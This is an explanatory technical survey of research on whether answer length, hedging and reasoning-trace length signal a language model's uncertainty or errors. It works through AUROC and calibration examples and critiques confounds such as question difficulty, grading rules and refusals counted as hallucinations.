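# Stylistic signs of uncertainty in language models, and what preference training does to them

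## What a stylistic tell is and how one is tested

A large language model writes by predicting what text comes next, and it will usually answer a factual question whether or not it has learned the fact. A stylistic tell is a feature of the text, such as length, hedging or vagueness, that is more common when the model lacks the knowledge it needs. The word comes from poker, where a tell is a mannerism that gives away a player's hand. Tells matter because most people who read a model's answer have little else to judge it by. They cannot see the probabilities the model gave its words, and they often asked because they did not know the answer.

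In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author. They told the model to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn.

A model in that position could reply in several ways. It could write only "15 June". It could write "I think it's 15 June, but I'm not sure." It could give a vaguer answer, such as "sometime in the first half of the year". Or it could write a paragraph explaining that Kalai is a computer scientist, that researchers often keep their birthdays private and that a personal web page would be the best place to check, without giving a date.

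The answer "15 June" is a confident error, a wrong answer with no expression of doubt. (Some studies use the term for a wrong answer to which the model gave a high probability.) "I think" and "I'm not sure" are hedges, phrases that weaken a claim. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) starts from the 1973 work of the linguist George Lakoff, who held that hedges can make things fuzzier or less fuzzy. Work on language models tends to treat words that strengthen a claim, such as "certainly", as a separate group called boosters.

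### Not knowing, being uncertain, sounding uncertain

In all four replies, the model either never learned the birthday or cannot retrieve it. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, devised a test for such gaps. They took trivia questions that two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, had answered wrongly, and asked each one again with different wording, instructions and sampling settings, but no added hints. For 62% of the questions, at least one version produced the right answer. One right answer in many tries was enough to count, so a few may have been lucky guesses, but the models must have held the rest of those facts in some form. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the fact. Experiments on tells often have to rely on it anyway, because a grader can check whether an answer is wrong.

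Uncertainty is a property of the model's output distribution, the probabilities it assigns to all the answers it might give. DeepSeek-V3's three dates suggest a wide spread. But a model can lack a fact and still show little spread, for instance because it learned a common misconception in training. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, distinguish these consistent errors from arbitrary ones, and their method is meant to detect only the arbitrary ones. Consistent errors are not rare. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, gave Qwen3-8B the same mathematics problems eight times each and compared its wrong answers. Two wrong answers to the same problem matched 38% of the time, and 51% when the model reasoned at length before answering.

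Readers must judge how uncertain a text sounds. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) collected five ratings of how confident each sentence sounded, on a scale from 0 to 100. A sentence with "If I recall correctly, it might have been" averaged 55, and one that opened with "I'm positive" averaged 90. A plain statement about where two people first met, with no hedge or booster, averaged 78. Readers seem to take a sentence without a hedge as a fairly strong claim.

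Researchers use different rules for counting hedges, so the same answer can count as hedged in one study and not in another. The extraction prompt in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) accepts phrases that would fit a sentence on any topic, such as "highly likely", and excludes topic-specific ones like "most biographical accounts indicate". In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) had human raters sort answers into hedged, qualified and assertive, with plain statements counted as qualified.

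The wording can also change while the model's knowledge stays the same. When Kim and colleagues used only instructions that demanded an answer, 36% of the questions the model had initially got wrong stayed wrong in every version, with no expression of doubt. They then added an instruction that allowed "I don't know" but supplied no facts, and the share fell to 4%. Nearly all the questions that left this group moved to one in which the model voiced doubt, though a single "I don't know" among many versions was enough to place a question there.

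A tell may be an unintended by-product of not knowing. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, liken wordy answers to human hesitation. In one of their examples, a model told to be as concise as possible was asked for the size of a dataset and wrote "It is very large" instead of the correct answer, 3029. Presumably nobody trained it to signal doubt that way. A tell may also be a deliberate report of uncertainty, as in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), which trains models to hedge the answers they are unsure of. Training for brevity could unintentionally remove a useful by-product, and training for modest language could add hedges that don't reflect real uncertainty.

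### How training shapes the wording

A base model has only been trained to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Post-training is all the later training that turns it into an assistant. It usually begins with fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training comes next. People, or another model, compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these judgments to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no separate reward model and adjusts the assistant to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Both methods act on the whole answer, so the assistant can learn a judge's like or dislike of hedges along with the judge's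 preference for correct facts.

Most benchmarks also encourage guessing. They give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing never lowers a score. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the trivia benchmark SimpleQA. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong, yet it scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

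### Measuring the model's own uncertainty

Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign each one a token probability. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer. Every factor is below 1, so long answers have low probabilities whatever they contain. For example, three tokens at 0.9 each give 0.73, and ten give 0.35. Researchers often average over the tokens to reduce this effect.

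Stated confidence is the number or phrase a model gives when asked how sure it is, as distinct from the hedges it uses without being asked. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked for a score from 0 to 10 and divided it by ten to compare it with the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer. They caution that this probability is not a gold standard, since it is often miscalibrated too.

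Semantic entropy measures how much repeated answers to the same question vary in meaning. Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and grouped two answers together if each implied the other, so "15 June" and "the fifteenth of June" would count as one. The entropy is −Σ p ln p, where p is each group's share of the total probability. They found that a simpler version, in which p is each group's share of the answers, works about as well. In this version, DeepSeek-V3's three different dates each have p = 1/3, so the entropy is ln 3, or about 1.10, the maximum for three answers. Three identical dates would have given zero.

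The grouping can treat a vague answer and a more specific one as different even when they agree. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes replied "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method counted these as different meanings and flagged the answer as unreliable.

As a model processes text, it computes a long vector of numbers, called the hidden state, at every layer and position. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from these vectors, such as whether the model's answer is wrong. It requires labelled examples and access to the model's internals, which ordinary users lack, but it may detect errors even when the wording shows no sign of them.

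Researchers can use such measures to test whether the text reflects the model's own uncertainty, separately from whether the answer is right. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes one way to do this. For each claim, the researcher compares how decisive the wording sounds with how rarely the model contradicts the claim when it answers again, then averages the match so that each confidence level counts equally. A score of 0.5 means that the wording is unrelated to the model's confidence. Current leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

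### AUROC and calibration error by hand

A tell predicts errors to the extent that it ranks wrong answers as more uncertain than right ones. The usual measure of this is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) expresses it as the probability that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a random right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

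Suppose the tell is length, and the wrong answers have 9, 7 and 3 words while the right answers have 2, 3 and 4. Each wrong answer is compared with each right one, which makes nine pairs. A pair scores 1 if the wrong answer is longer, 0 if it is shorter and 0.5 if there is a tie.

| | Right, 2 words | Right, 3 words | Right, 4 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 9 words | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, 7 words | 1 | 1 | 1 |
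| Wrong, 3 words | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The total is 7.5 out of 9, so the AUROC is 0.83. The AUROC depends only on the order of the lengths, so it would be the same if the nine-word answer had been ninety words long.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and six are right, the gap is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps across bins, weighted by the number of answers in each. Length has no calibration error until someone converts it into a probability, because a word count is not an estimate of how often the answer is right.

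A signal can do well on one of AUROC and calibration error and badly on the other. If the six right answers among the ten carry 92% confidence and the four wrong ones 87%, every right answer ranks above every wrong one, so the AUROC is a perfect 1. But average confidence is still 90% and accuracy 60%, so the calibration error with all ten in one bin is still 0.3. Putting the two groups in separate bins raises it to about 0.4. If the model instead gives all ten answers 60% confidence, calibration error drops to zero, but the AUROC is 0.5 because right and wrong answers have the same confidence.

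This happens with real models too. Althoubi combined six signals, including length and hedging, into one confidence score, fitted it to one family of models and applied it to another. Five of six such transfers kept an AUROC above 0.8. But a score fitted to Google's Gemma 3 had a calibration error of 0.343 on the Olmo 3 models, compared with 0.097 for one fitted to Olmo 3. A rule like "distrust anything below 70%" chosen for Gemma 3 would therefore not have carried over to Olmo 3, even though the ranking mostly held up.

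### What else can look like a tell

Question difficulty is the most obvious confound. Hard problems take longer to work through and also go wrong more often, so length can predict errors even when it doesn't reflect doubt, and longer texts contain more hedges simply because they contain more words. Althoubi counted expressions such as "maybe" and "wait" in Qwen3-8B's answers to mathematics problems and got an AUROC of 0.807. After a statistical correction for length, it fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. Sadi and colleagues controlled for difficulty by asking each of 142 questions twice, once in full and once without the name or detail that identifies its subject, so that each question served as its own comparison.

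Task type also matters. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a test of models that interpret chest X-rays, length predicted invented findings with an AUROC of 0.782 overall, but only 0.449 on narrow questions with short answers, since those answers hardly differed in length. Multiple-choice tests add the problem of lucky guesses. Gemma 3 12B got 38.6% right on a hard four-option science test where pure guessing earns 25%. If it either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the options, it knew about 18%, and more than half of its correct answers were luck. No signal from the model's output can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Althoubi calculates that even a perfect detector of guessing could not exceed an AUROC of 0.735 on that test, so a score of 0.6 there is better than it looks.

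The result of a test also depends on how replies are graded. A reply that declines to answer is neither right nor wrong, but many studies have to classify it somehow, and *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) counts refusals as hallucinations. Refusals are full of phrases like "I'm not sure", so under that rule a hedge counter that only detects refusals may appear to detect false claims. Raters can also count refusals as errors by accident. Sadi and colleagues found 247 replies, nearly all of them to the incomplete questions, that only asked for clarification or declined, and that their raters had mostly marked as wrong. The two raters had agreed closely because both were making the same mistake. A grader's errors can also correlate with the tell being tested. Santilli and colleagues showed that some automatic graders, which score an answer by its word overlap with a reference, mark down long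 answers even when they are correct, which makes length look like a good predictor of errors. When another language model graded the answers instead, length dropped to the bottom of their ranking.

Finally, some models habitually hedge more than others. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) counted expressions of uncertainty in the output of several small models trained only to predict text. GPT-2 Medium, an English model, used them in 4.0% of samples on familiar topics and 3.7% on unfamiliar ones, which is no real difference. Japanese models trained on Wikipedia, where hedges are scarce, never exceeded 0.7%, even on events that could not have happened. Assistants vary too. In the experiment by Sadi and colleagues, Gemma 4 31B hedged 39% of its wrong answers and Nemotron 3 Super under 18%, although their error rates were similar. A reader used to Gemma would therefore trust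 Nemotron's unhedged answers too much.

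## Answer length in short factual questions

If the right answer to a question is one to three words long, extra words are easy to count. A model asked when *Pride and Prejudice* came out can just write "1813". A longer answer may mean that the model lacks the fact, or only that its training favoured full sentences. Researchers have tested whether length separates wrong answers from right ones, and a few have also compared length with the model's own uncertainty.

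### Verbosity compensation

In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang and colleagues coined the term "verbosity compensation" for cases where a model is told to be concise but gives an answer that could be shortened without losing information. They tested 14 models on about 2,400 questions with reference answers of at most three words. They instructed the models to answer with a single phrase, then in three words, without explaining or repeating the question. They counted any answer of more than three tokens as verbose. This rule is crude because it treats one extra word the same as a whole paragraph, but anyone can apply it without judging the content.

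Four of the five datasets come with a text to read. Qasper has questions about research papers on language processing, and a set drawn from the LongBench benchmark requires facts from several passages. NarrativeQA covers whole books and film scripts, and NQ30 puts the answer in the middle of 30 documents. The fifth, adapted from the exam benchmark MMLU, relies on what the model learned in training, though the researchers left the multiple-choice options in as hints. The study therefore mostly tests reading, and a wrong answer usually means the model failed to find something in a text. The NarrativeQA texts average 70,000 words, but the seven open-weight models could take in at most 8,000 tokens, so they saw only the opening and in some cases couldn't have found the answer.

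Every model gave some verbose answers on every dataset, and about a third of all answers were verbose. Llama-3-70B had the lowest average rate, 13.6%. The paper's headline figure for GPT-4, 50.4%, is GPT-4o's rate on NarrativeQA alone. GPT-4o's average across the datasets is 29.4%. The paper also lists an average of 74.2% for Mistral-7B, which must be a mistake because that model's highest rate on any single dataset is 63.8%. Its five rates average either 48% or 54%, depending on which of two printed figures for NarrativeQA is correct.

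The researchers then read verbose answers that were at least partly wrong and sorted them into five types. One is needless formatting, such as quotation marks around the answer. The table has an example of each of the other four types.

| Type | Question | Correct answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | What is the size of the dataset? | 3029 | It is very large |
| Repeating the question | Which genus has more species, Dracula or Pistacia? | Dracula | Pistacia has more species |
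| Enumerating | What costumes are the teenagers forced to wear? | Bunny costumes | Pig, donkey, rabbit |
| Extra detail | Which NFL player holds the record for the 40-yard dash? | Jakeem Grant | Chris Johnson 4.24 seconds |

Of these four, only "It is very large" is noticeably evasive. "Pistacia has more species" is a flat assertion, and the running time makes the wrong name look better researched. So length can be a sign of uncertainty even when the wording doesn't sound doubtful. The mix of types also varied a lot. Gemini 1.5 Flash mostly repeated the question on MMLU (68% of the answers examined) and most often listed several candidates on Qasper (48%). The researchers left fully correct answers out of this exercise, so it can't show which type is the worst sign.

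The study measured accuracy by recall, the share of the words in the reference answer that also appear in the model's answer. The largest gap was for Llama-3-70B on Qasper, where concise answers had a recall of 55.8% and verbose ones 28.2%, a difference of 27.6 points. The average gap over all models and datasets was 12.1 points, and verbose answers did better in 7 of the 70 combinations of model and dataset, four of them on NarrativeQA. Recall favours long answers, since extra words can add matches but never remove them, so a fairer measure might have shown a larger gap. However, refusals could have inflated the measured gap, because an answer like "The article does not say" would count as verbose and usually score zero, and none of the five types of verbose answer covers it.

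The extra words rarely contained the right answer. Cutting Llama-3-8B's verbose answers on Qasper to their first four tokens lowered recall only from 44.9% to 43.1%.

To see whether answer length reflects a model's uncertainty as well as its errors, Zhang and colleagues looked at three open-weight models and one closed one. For the open models they used perplexity, which measures how improbable the answer's tokens were, on average, according to the model. For the closed model they measured how much repeated answers to the same question disagreed. Uncertainty rose with length in all four models, most sharply at around three tokens, where answers start to count as verbose.

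They also had a small model answer each question first and sent the question to a larger, more expensive model if the answer was verbose. With Mistral-7B and GPT-4o, this gave better answers for the same money than sending questions at random or sending those where Mistral's perplexity was highest.

More capable models were not clearly less prone to the problem. GPT-4o's average recall gap was 15.5 points, wider than the group average. On two of the five datasets, models that ranked higher in a public chatbot comparison had somewhat smaller gaps relative to their accuracy, but the other three showed almost no relationship. All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

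### Length as an error detector

*The Illusion of Progress* comes closer to testing stored knowledge, because its questions have no accompanying text. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B about 11,600 questions from NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA and asked for answers as brief as possible, which GPT-4o-mini graded. For each question they took one main answer and ten more varied samples, then measured the length of the main answer and the mean and standard deviation of the samples' lengths.

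The table gives the AUROC of each measure, averaged over the three datasets, when the prompt included five example questions with short answers. It also lists three established detectors. One of them, EigenScore, measures how much the model's hidden states differ between repeated answers.

| Signal | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of ten samples | 0.721 | 0.713 |
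| Variation in length across samples | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |

Answer length does well for such a simple measure. The length of a single Mistral answer is about as informative as EigenScore, which requires ten answers and access to the model's internals. On average, though, semantic entropy beat all three length measures for both models, so the paper's suggestion that length can match or exceed it holds only on individual datasets. Without the example answers in the prompt, semantic entropy's lead grew, and the AUROC for the length of one answer fell to about 0.64 for both models. Variation in length is the least dependable of the three measures, since it was the best for Llama and the worst for Mistral.

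Some of the elaborate detectors may work partly because they track answer length. *The Illusion of Progress* reports that EigenScore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. For semantic entropy, it was 0.44 and 0.63. A detector that tracks length this closely may provide little information beyond a word count.

Santilli and colleagues' warning about graders that penalise long answers also applies here. When the researchers graded Mistral's answers by word overlap with the reference, the length of a single answer had an AUROC of 0.908 without example answers. When GPT-4o-mini graded the same answers, the AUROC fell to 0.644.

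### Refusals counted as errors

The study counted refusals as hallucinations, which is a problem even for the figures from the better grader. A refusal such as "I don't have enough information to answer this question" is much longer than an answer such as "Paris". If many of the supposed hallucinations were refusals, length might mainly be a sign of refusal, which any reader can already spot.

The paper gives no results with refusals removed, but its counts are enough to work out a worst case. AUROC is an average over the answers counted as wrong, so it can be divided into a part for refusals and a part for false claims. For Llama on SQuAD, 924 of roughly 3,390 supposed hallucinations were refusals, or 27%. Suppose that every refusal was longer than every correct answer, so that refusals alone had an AUROC of 1. If A is the AUROC for false claims, then 0.687 = 0.27 × 1 + 0.73 × A, which makes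 A about 0.57. The same calculation for each model and dataset gives:

| Model and dataset | Refusals | Share of supposed hallucinations | Reported AUROC | Worst case for false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NQ-Open | 692 | 27% | 0.686 | 0.57 |
| Llama, SQuAD | 924 | 27% | 0.687 | 0.57 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 95 | 8% | 0.640 | 0.61 |
| Mistral, NQ-Open | 117 | 5% | 0.664 | 0.65 |
| Mistral, SQuAD | 230 | 7% | 0.685 | 0.66 |
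| Mistral, TriviaQA | 11 | 1% | 0.729 | 0.73 |

Refusals could therefore account for much of Llama's result on two datasets, but they cannot account for Mistral's, because Mistral refused only 11 of 3,842 questions on TriviaQA, where length best distinguished wrong answers from right ones. The true figures for false claims are probably above the worst case, since some refusals are as short as "Unknown". Wrong answers therefore seem to run longer than right ones in these two models, though the effect may be small for Llama.

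### Where length fails

Answer length can look like a good detector of errors because a dataset mixes different kinds of question. In the chest X-ray study *HalluCXR*, length predicted errors well overall but not on targeted questions. The study gave six models 856 images and made three requests about each: describe everything visible, suggest possible diagnoses, and say whether a particular finding is present. An answer counted as hallucinated if it invented a finding or left one out. Answers about possible diagnoses were long, and the five models that write free text hallucinated in at least 96% of theirs. Answers to the targeted yes-or-no questions were much shorter, and the error rate was between 21% and 65%. A long answer was therefore a sign of the kind of question asked, and one kind led to errors far more often.

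Looking at each request separately removes that problem, but the results still mix different models. Length had an AUROC of 0.789 on possible diagnoses and 0.645 on full descriptions. The sixth model, BiomedCLIP, picks labels from a fixed list instead of writing text, so its output averages only 128 characters. It also had the lowest error rate on possible diagnoses, at 79%, and the paper's figures imply that it produced about two thirds of the error-free answers to that request. Much of the 0.789 may therefore come from telling BiomedCLIP apart from the other five models. The paper also gives figures for individual models, as high as 0.908 for InternVL2, but these combine all three requests. None of the figures covers a single model on a single request, which is what a doctor using one system for one task would need.

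The failure on targeted questions is easier to explain. The model had to begin with yes or no and add only a brief explanation, so right and wrong answers had little room to differ in length.

Another radiology study found almost no relationship between answer length and correctness. Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, gave 34 models 169 multiple-choice questions. When the models answered unaided, correct answers were slightly longer than wrong ones, with medians of 280 and 256 tokens. The difference was statistically significant but tiny. It corresponds to an AUROC of 0.48 for using longer answers to predict errors, slightly worse than guessing. When the models also received a report of relevant evidence, the medians were 660 tokens for correct answers and 668 for wrong ones, and the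 AUROC was 0.50.

That comparison seems to pool answers from all 34 models. If the stronger models also wrote more, pooling could hide a tendency for each model to write more when it was wrong. The task also differs from the trivia tests because the model selects an option from a list. It never has to produce the missing fact, and most of its words explain the choice. People who use such a system shouldn't infer anything from the length of the explanation.

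A further complication is that longer texts contain more chances for error. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 measures of uncertainty with a simple token count. One test used summaries and other texts based on supplied documents, averaging nearly 200 tokens, and counted a whole response as hallucinated if it contained a single unsupported passage. For Llama-2-13B, the token count predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.75, better than every measure of uncertainty. The share of hallucinated responses rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. If each sentence carried the same small risk of error, a pattern like this would appear even in a model whose response length was unrelated to its uncertainty.

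When Agnimo and colleagues divided the responses into fifths by length and compared only those within the same fifth, the average AUROC of the token count dropped to between 0.54 and 0.57. Some drop is inevitable because lengths vary less within a fifth. Still, the result means that the count was useful for comparing a very long response with a very short one, but nearly useless for comparing two of similar length.

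On some questions the pattern reverses, and shorter answers are less accurate. *AdversaRiskQA* (2026) tested models on questions that contain a false statement. For example, one question assumes that drinking milk protects against prostate cancer and asks how diet relates to the risk. A good answer must both correct the mistake and answer the question. Answers under 200 characters were less accurate on average than those of 400 to 800 characters, probably because the short ones were too brief to include the correction. *AdversaRiskQA* cautions that the complexity of the question also affects length. Still, a filter that favored short answers would perform badly on these questions.

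A gap in length may have nothing to do with a model's ignorance if the wrong answers were written on purpose. *Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) analysed 15,443 pairs of answers to questions about company filings. The hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0, but a language model had written both sets for a benchmark, with instructions to make the hallucinated ones false. The shortest false answer had 28 words, whereas a quarter of the faithful ones had two words or fewer. That probably reflects the instructions for writing false answers more than a lack of knowledge. The same objection applies to some of the evidence for length as a sign of hallucination in *The Illusion of Progress*, which cites a similar gap in HaluEval, another benchmark where a model wrote many of the hallucinations on request.

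### Why a model might write more when it is unsure

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the extra length begins with the first token. If the model is confident, one informative token has nearly all the probability and the answer starts with it. If it isn't, the probability is spread over several candidates, and a safe, uninformative opening can be the most likely choice. Such an opening usually can't stand alone, so the model has to keep writing.

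In one example from Qasper, Llama-3-8B was asked for the average length of the sentences in a dataset, which was 15.5. The model gave the token "Average" a probability of 0.48, an opening quotation mark 0.29 and "15" only 0.18. It then wrote "Average sentence length: 16.5 words". When asked about the number of people in a sample, it gave "34" a probability of 0.98 and then wrote the correct answer, 34,432.

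The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is six examples from one model on one dataset. The three concise answers all contain the correct answer and the three verbose ones are all wrong, so we can't tell whether a flat distribution goes with length, with error or with both. Some of the spread also seems to come from punctuation. In one verbose example, the top two candidates were a quotation mark (0.59) and "13" (0.36), and the model answered "13 times larger" in quotation marks. It might well have given the same wrong answer whichever it started with. A better test would block the uninformative opening and see whether the model then produced a short wrong answer, a short right one or another evasion.

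*The Illusion of Progress* instead attributes the extra length to what follows a mistake. Once a model has written something false, it adds context to keep the text coherent, and one error leads to more. This could happen in a paragraph, but it fits less well with answers that are only a few words too long. Under the first-token explanation, uncertainty should be visible before the model makes any claim, whereas a snowballing error could start from a claim the model was quite sure of. Neither paper ran an experiment to distinguish the two explanations.

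The cause of this habit is also unclear. Preference training could encourage long answers whether or not the model is unsure, which would make length a less reliable sign of uncertainty. Or it could teach models to pad answers specifically when they have nothing better to say. These studies can't distinguish the two, because none of them compares the habit before and after preference training. All 14 models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment had been through post-training, as had the Llama and Mistral models in *The Illusion of Progress*. A direct test would give the same questions to a base model and to the assistant made from it. The prompt with five short example answers would suit this test well, since a base model can imitate examples without being trained to follow instructions.

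## Length and wording of reasoning traces

A reasoning trace is the text that some models write before their final answer, in which they try approaches, check steps and change course. Developers train models to write traces through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, or by fine-tuning them on another reasoning model's traces. A trace gives a reader far more text to examine than a short answer does. In Althoubi's experiments, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 7,066 tokens per problem with its reasoning mode on and 1,674 with it off.

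The extra text does contain information about errors. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) tracked the next-token uncertainty of five models over their traces. The shape of the resulting curve predicted whether the final answer was right, with an AUROC of up to 0.807. But the paper also notes that reinforcement learning rewards a correct answer whether or not the trace is valid. That reward therefore doesn't require a trace to report the model's doubts accurately.

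### The dispute over reasoning training

In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) compared an ordinary assistant, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, with four reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-32B. They call the assistant the "base model", but it had already been through post-training, so their comparison is about reasoning training in particular. Only two of the four reasoning models, iw-SFT and OpenThinker2, started from that assistant. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of ten benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, and also stated its confidence. The table gives the AUROC of response length, averaged over the benchmarks, for three ways of asking.

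| Prompt asks for | Ordinary assistant | iw-SFT | OpenThinker2 | Skywork-OR1 | R1-Distill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A confidence phrase | 0.573 | 0.756 | 0.743 | 0.709 | 0.679 |
| A confidence number | 0.598 | 0.738 | 0.738 | 0.721 | 0.685 |
| Five guesses with confidence | 0.631 | 0.703 | 0.754 | 0.714 | 0.651 |

Length was a weak sign of uncertainty in the assistant but a useful one in the reasoning models, where it did about as well as stated confidence. Putting the two on the same scale and adding them gave the best result in 110 of 120 comparisons.

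The training algorithm could have caused this by accident. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, divides the penalty for a wrong response by its length, so a long wrong answer is penalized less per token than a short one. Devic and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen2.5 assistant on mathematics with GRPO and with a version that removes this bias. The average AUROC of length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with GRPO and to 0.591 with the corrected version. The increase therefore doesn't depend on the bias, though both gains are small.

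Althoubi disputes that reasoning training is what makes length informative. He tested eight models on five benchmarks. Four of the eight are Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, each with its reasoning mode on and off, so the weights are identical within each pair. The main benchmark was MATH-500, which has 500 mathematics problems with open-ended answers. The last column below is the MATH-500 figure minus the loss he reports.

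| Model | Reasoning | Length AUROC, MATH-500 | Length AUROC, other four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | No | 0.929 | 0.709 |
| Gemma 3 12B | No | 0.893 | 0.713 |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 0.854 | 0.727 |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 0.838 | 0.727 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Yes | 0.897 | 0.736 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 0.868 | 0.739 |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 0.865 | 0.754 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Yes | 0.857 | 0.778 |

On MATH-500, the averages are 0.872 with reasoning and 0.878 without, and a model that does not reason has the highest figure. Comparing Qwen3 with its reasoning mode on and off can't settle what training does, because switching the mode off changes what the model writes but leaves all its reasoning training in the weights. The argument therefore depends on the two Gemma 3 models, which Althoubi describes as having had no reasoning post-training. They would be much weaker evidence if Google rewarded them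 for correct mathematics answers at any stage.

The other four benchmarks also favour reasoning slightly, which is the direction Devic and colleagues reported. Length scored 0.079 to 0.220 lower there, but all four reasoning rows were above all four others, with averages of 0.752 and 0.719. Althoubi treats the drop as a failure to carry over to new benchmarks. However, a token count has no parameters to fit, and about three quarters of the problems in those benchmarks are multiple-choice, so much of the drop probably comes from the format.

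Althoubi also uses format to reconcile the two studies. The AUROC of length was between 0.757 and 0.965 on open-ended mathematics, and between 0.521 and 0.798 on multiple choice, where response lengths vary less. Format can't be the whole explanation, because the gap was large on both of the benchmarks with short free-form answers that Devic and colleagues used. On TriviaQA, when the prompt asked for a confidence phrase, length had an AUROC of 0.608 for the assistant and 0.851 for OpenThinker2. When the prompt asked for five guesses, the assistant's AUROC was 0.759, and most of the gap disappeared.

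The more important factor may be whether something makes the model write more on questions that are harder for it. Mathematics problems do this for any model that shows its working, because harder problems take more steps. Trivia questions need no working, so an ordinary assistant can answer in one sentence whether or not it has learned the answer. Reasoning training makes a model search further, and asking for five guesses might have a similar effect. If so, length can signal uncertainty even without reasoning training on tasks that need written work, and the training extends this signal to questions that don't. Testing this would require comparing one model before and after reasoning training on both mathematics and trivia, which neither study did.

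### Hard problems and missing facts

A model may write a long trace on a hard problem and still solve it. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B averaged about 16,000 tokens on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and got 72% right. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, it averaged about 9,500 tokens and got 63% right. Rejecting answers with the longest traces would remove the AIME answers first, although the model was wrong more often on GPQA-Diamond.

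Devic and colleagues studied the effect of difficulty using 10,000 mathematics problems whose difficulty a language model had rated. OpenThinker2's correct traces were longer on problems with higher ratings. Among problems with the same rating, length still distinguished correct traces from incorrect ones better than chance, but those problems can still differ in difficulty.

Comparing repeated answers to the same problem is a better control, because difficulty can't explain a difference in their length. *ShorterBetter* (2025) had two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 answer each of 150 mathematics problems ten times, then kept the problems with both right and wrong answers. Wrong answers were longer than right ones to the same problem by an average of 5,541 tokens in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5,910 in the 7-billion-parameter one.

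Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared different models on the same puzzle, with one attempt per model. In the main task, H-ARC, the solver has to work out a rule from coloured grids. Wrong traces were about 2.2 times as long as right ones overall, but only about 26% longer on the same puzzle, so most of the overall difference came from harder puzzles. People's successful attempts at a puzzle, by contrast, lasted longer than their failed ones, perhaps because some people gave up early.

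It is less certain whether correct or wrong traces are longer on Cortes, a test of reasoning about relations. In an analysis of the models alone, correct traces were longer than wrong ones on the same item. When Wang analysed models and people together, wrong traces were longer. Each model made only five to eight errors, so both results are weak evidence. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) also found that Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly better on longer traces, scoring 0.50 on its shortest quarter and 0.58 on its longest, where 1 is perfect. Only two models had a statistically significant correlation between length and score, and both correlations were below 0.2.

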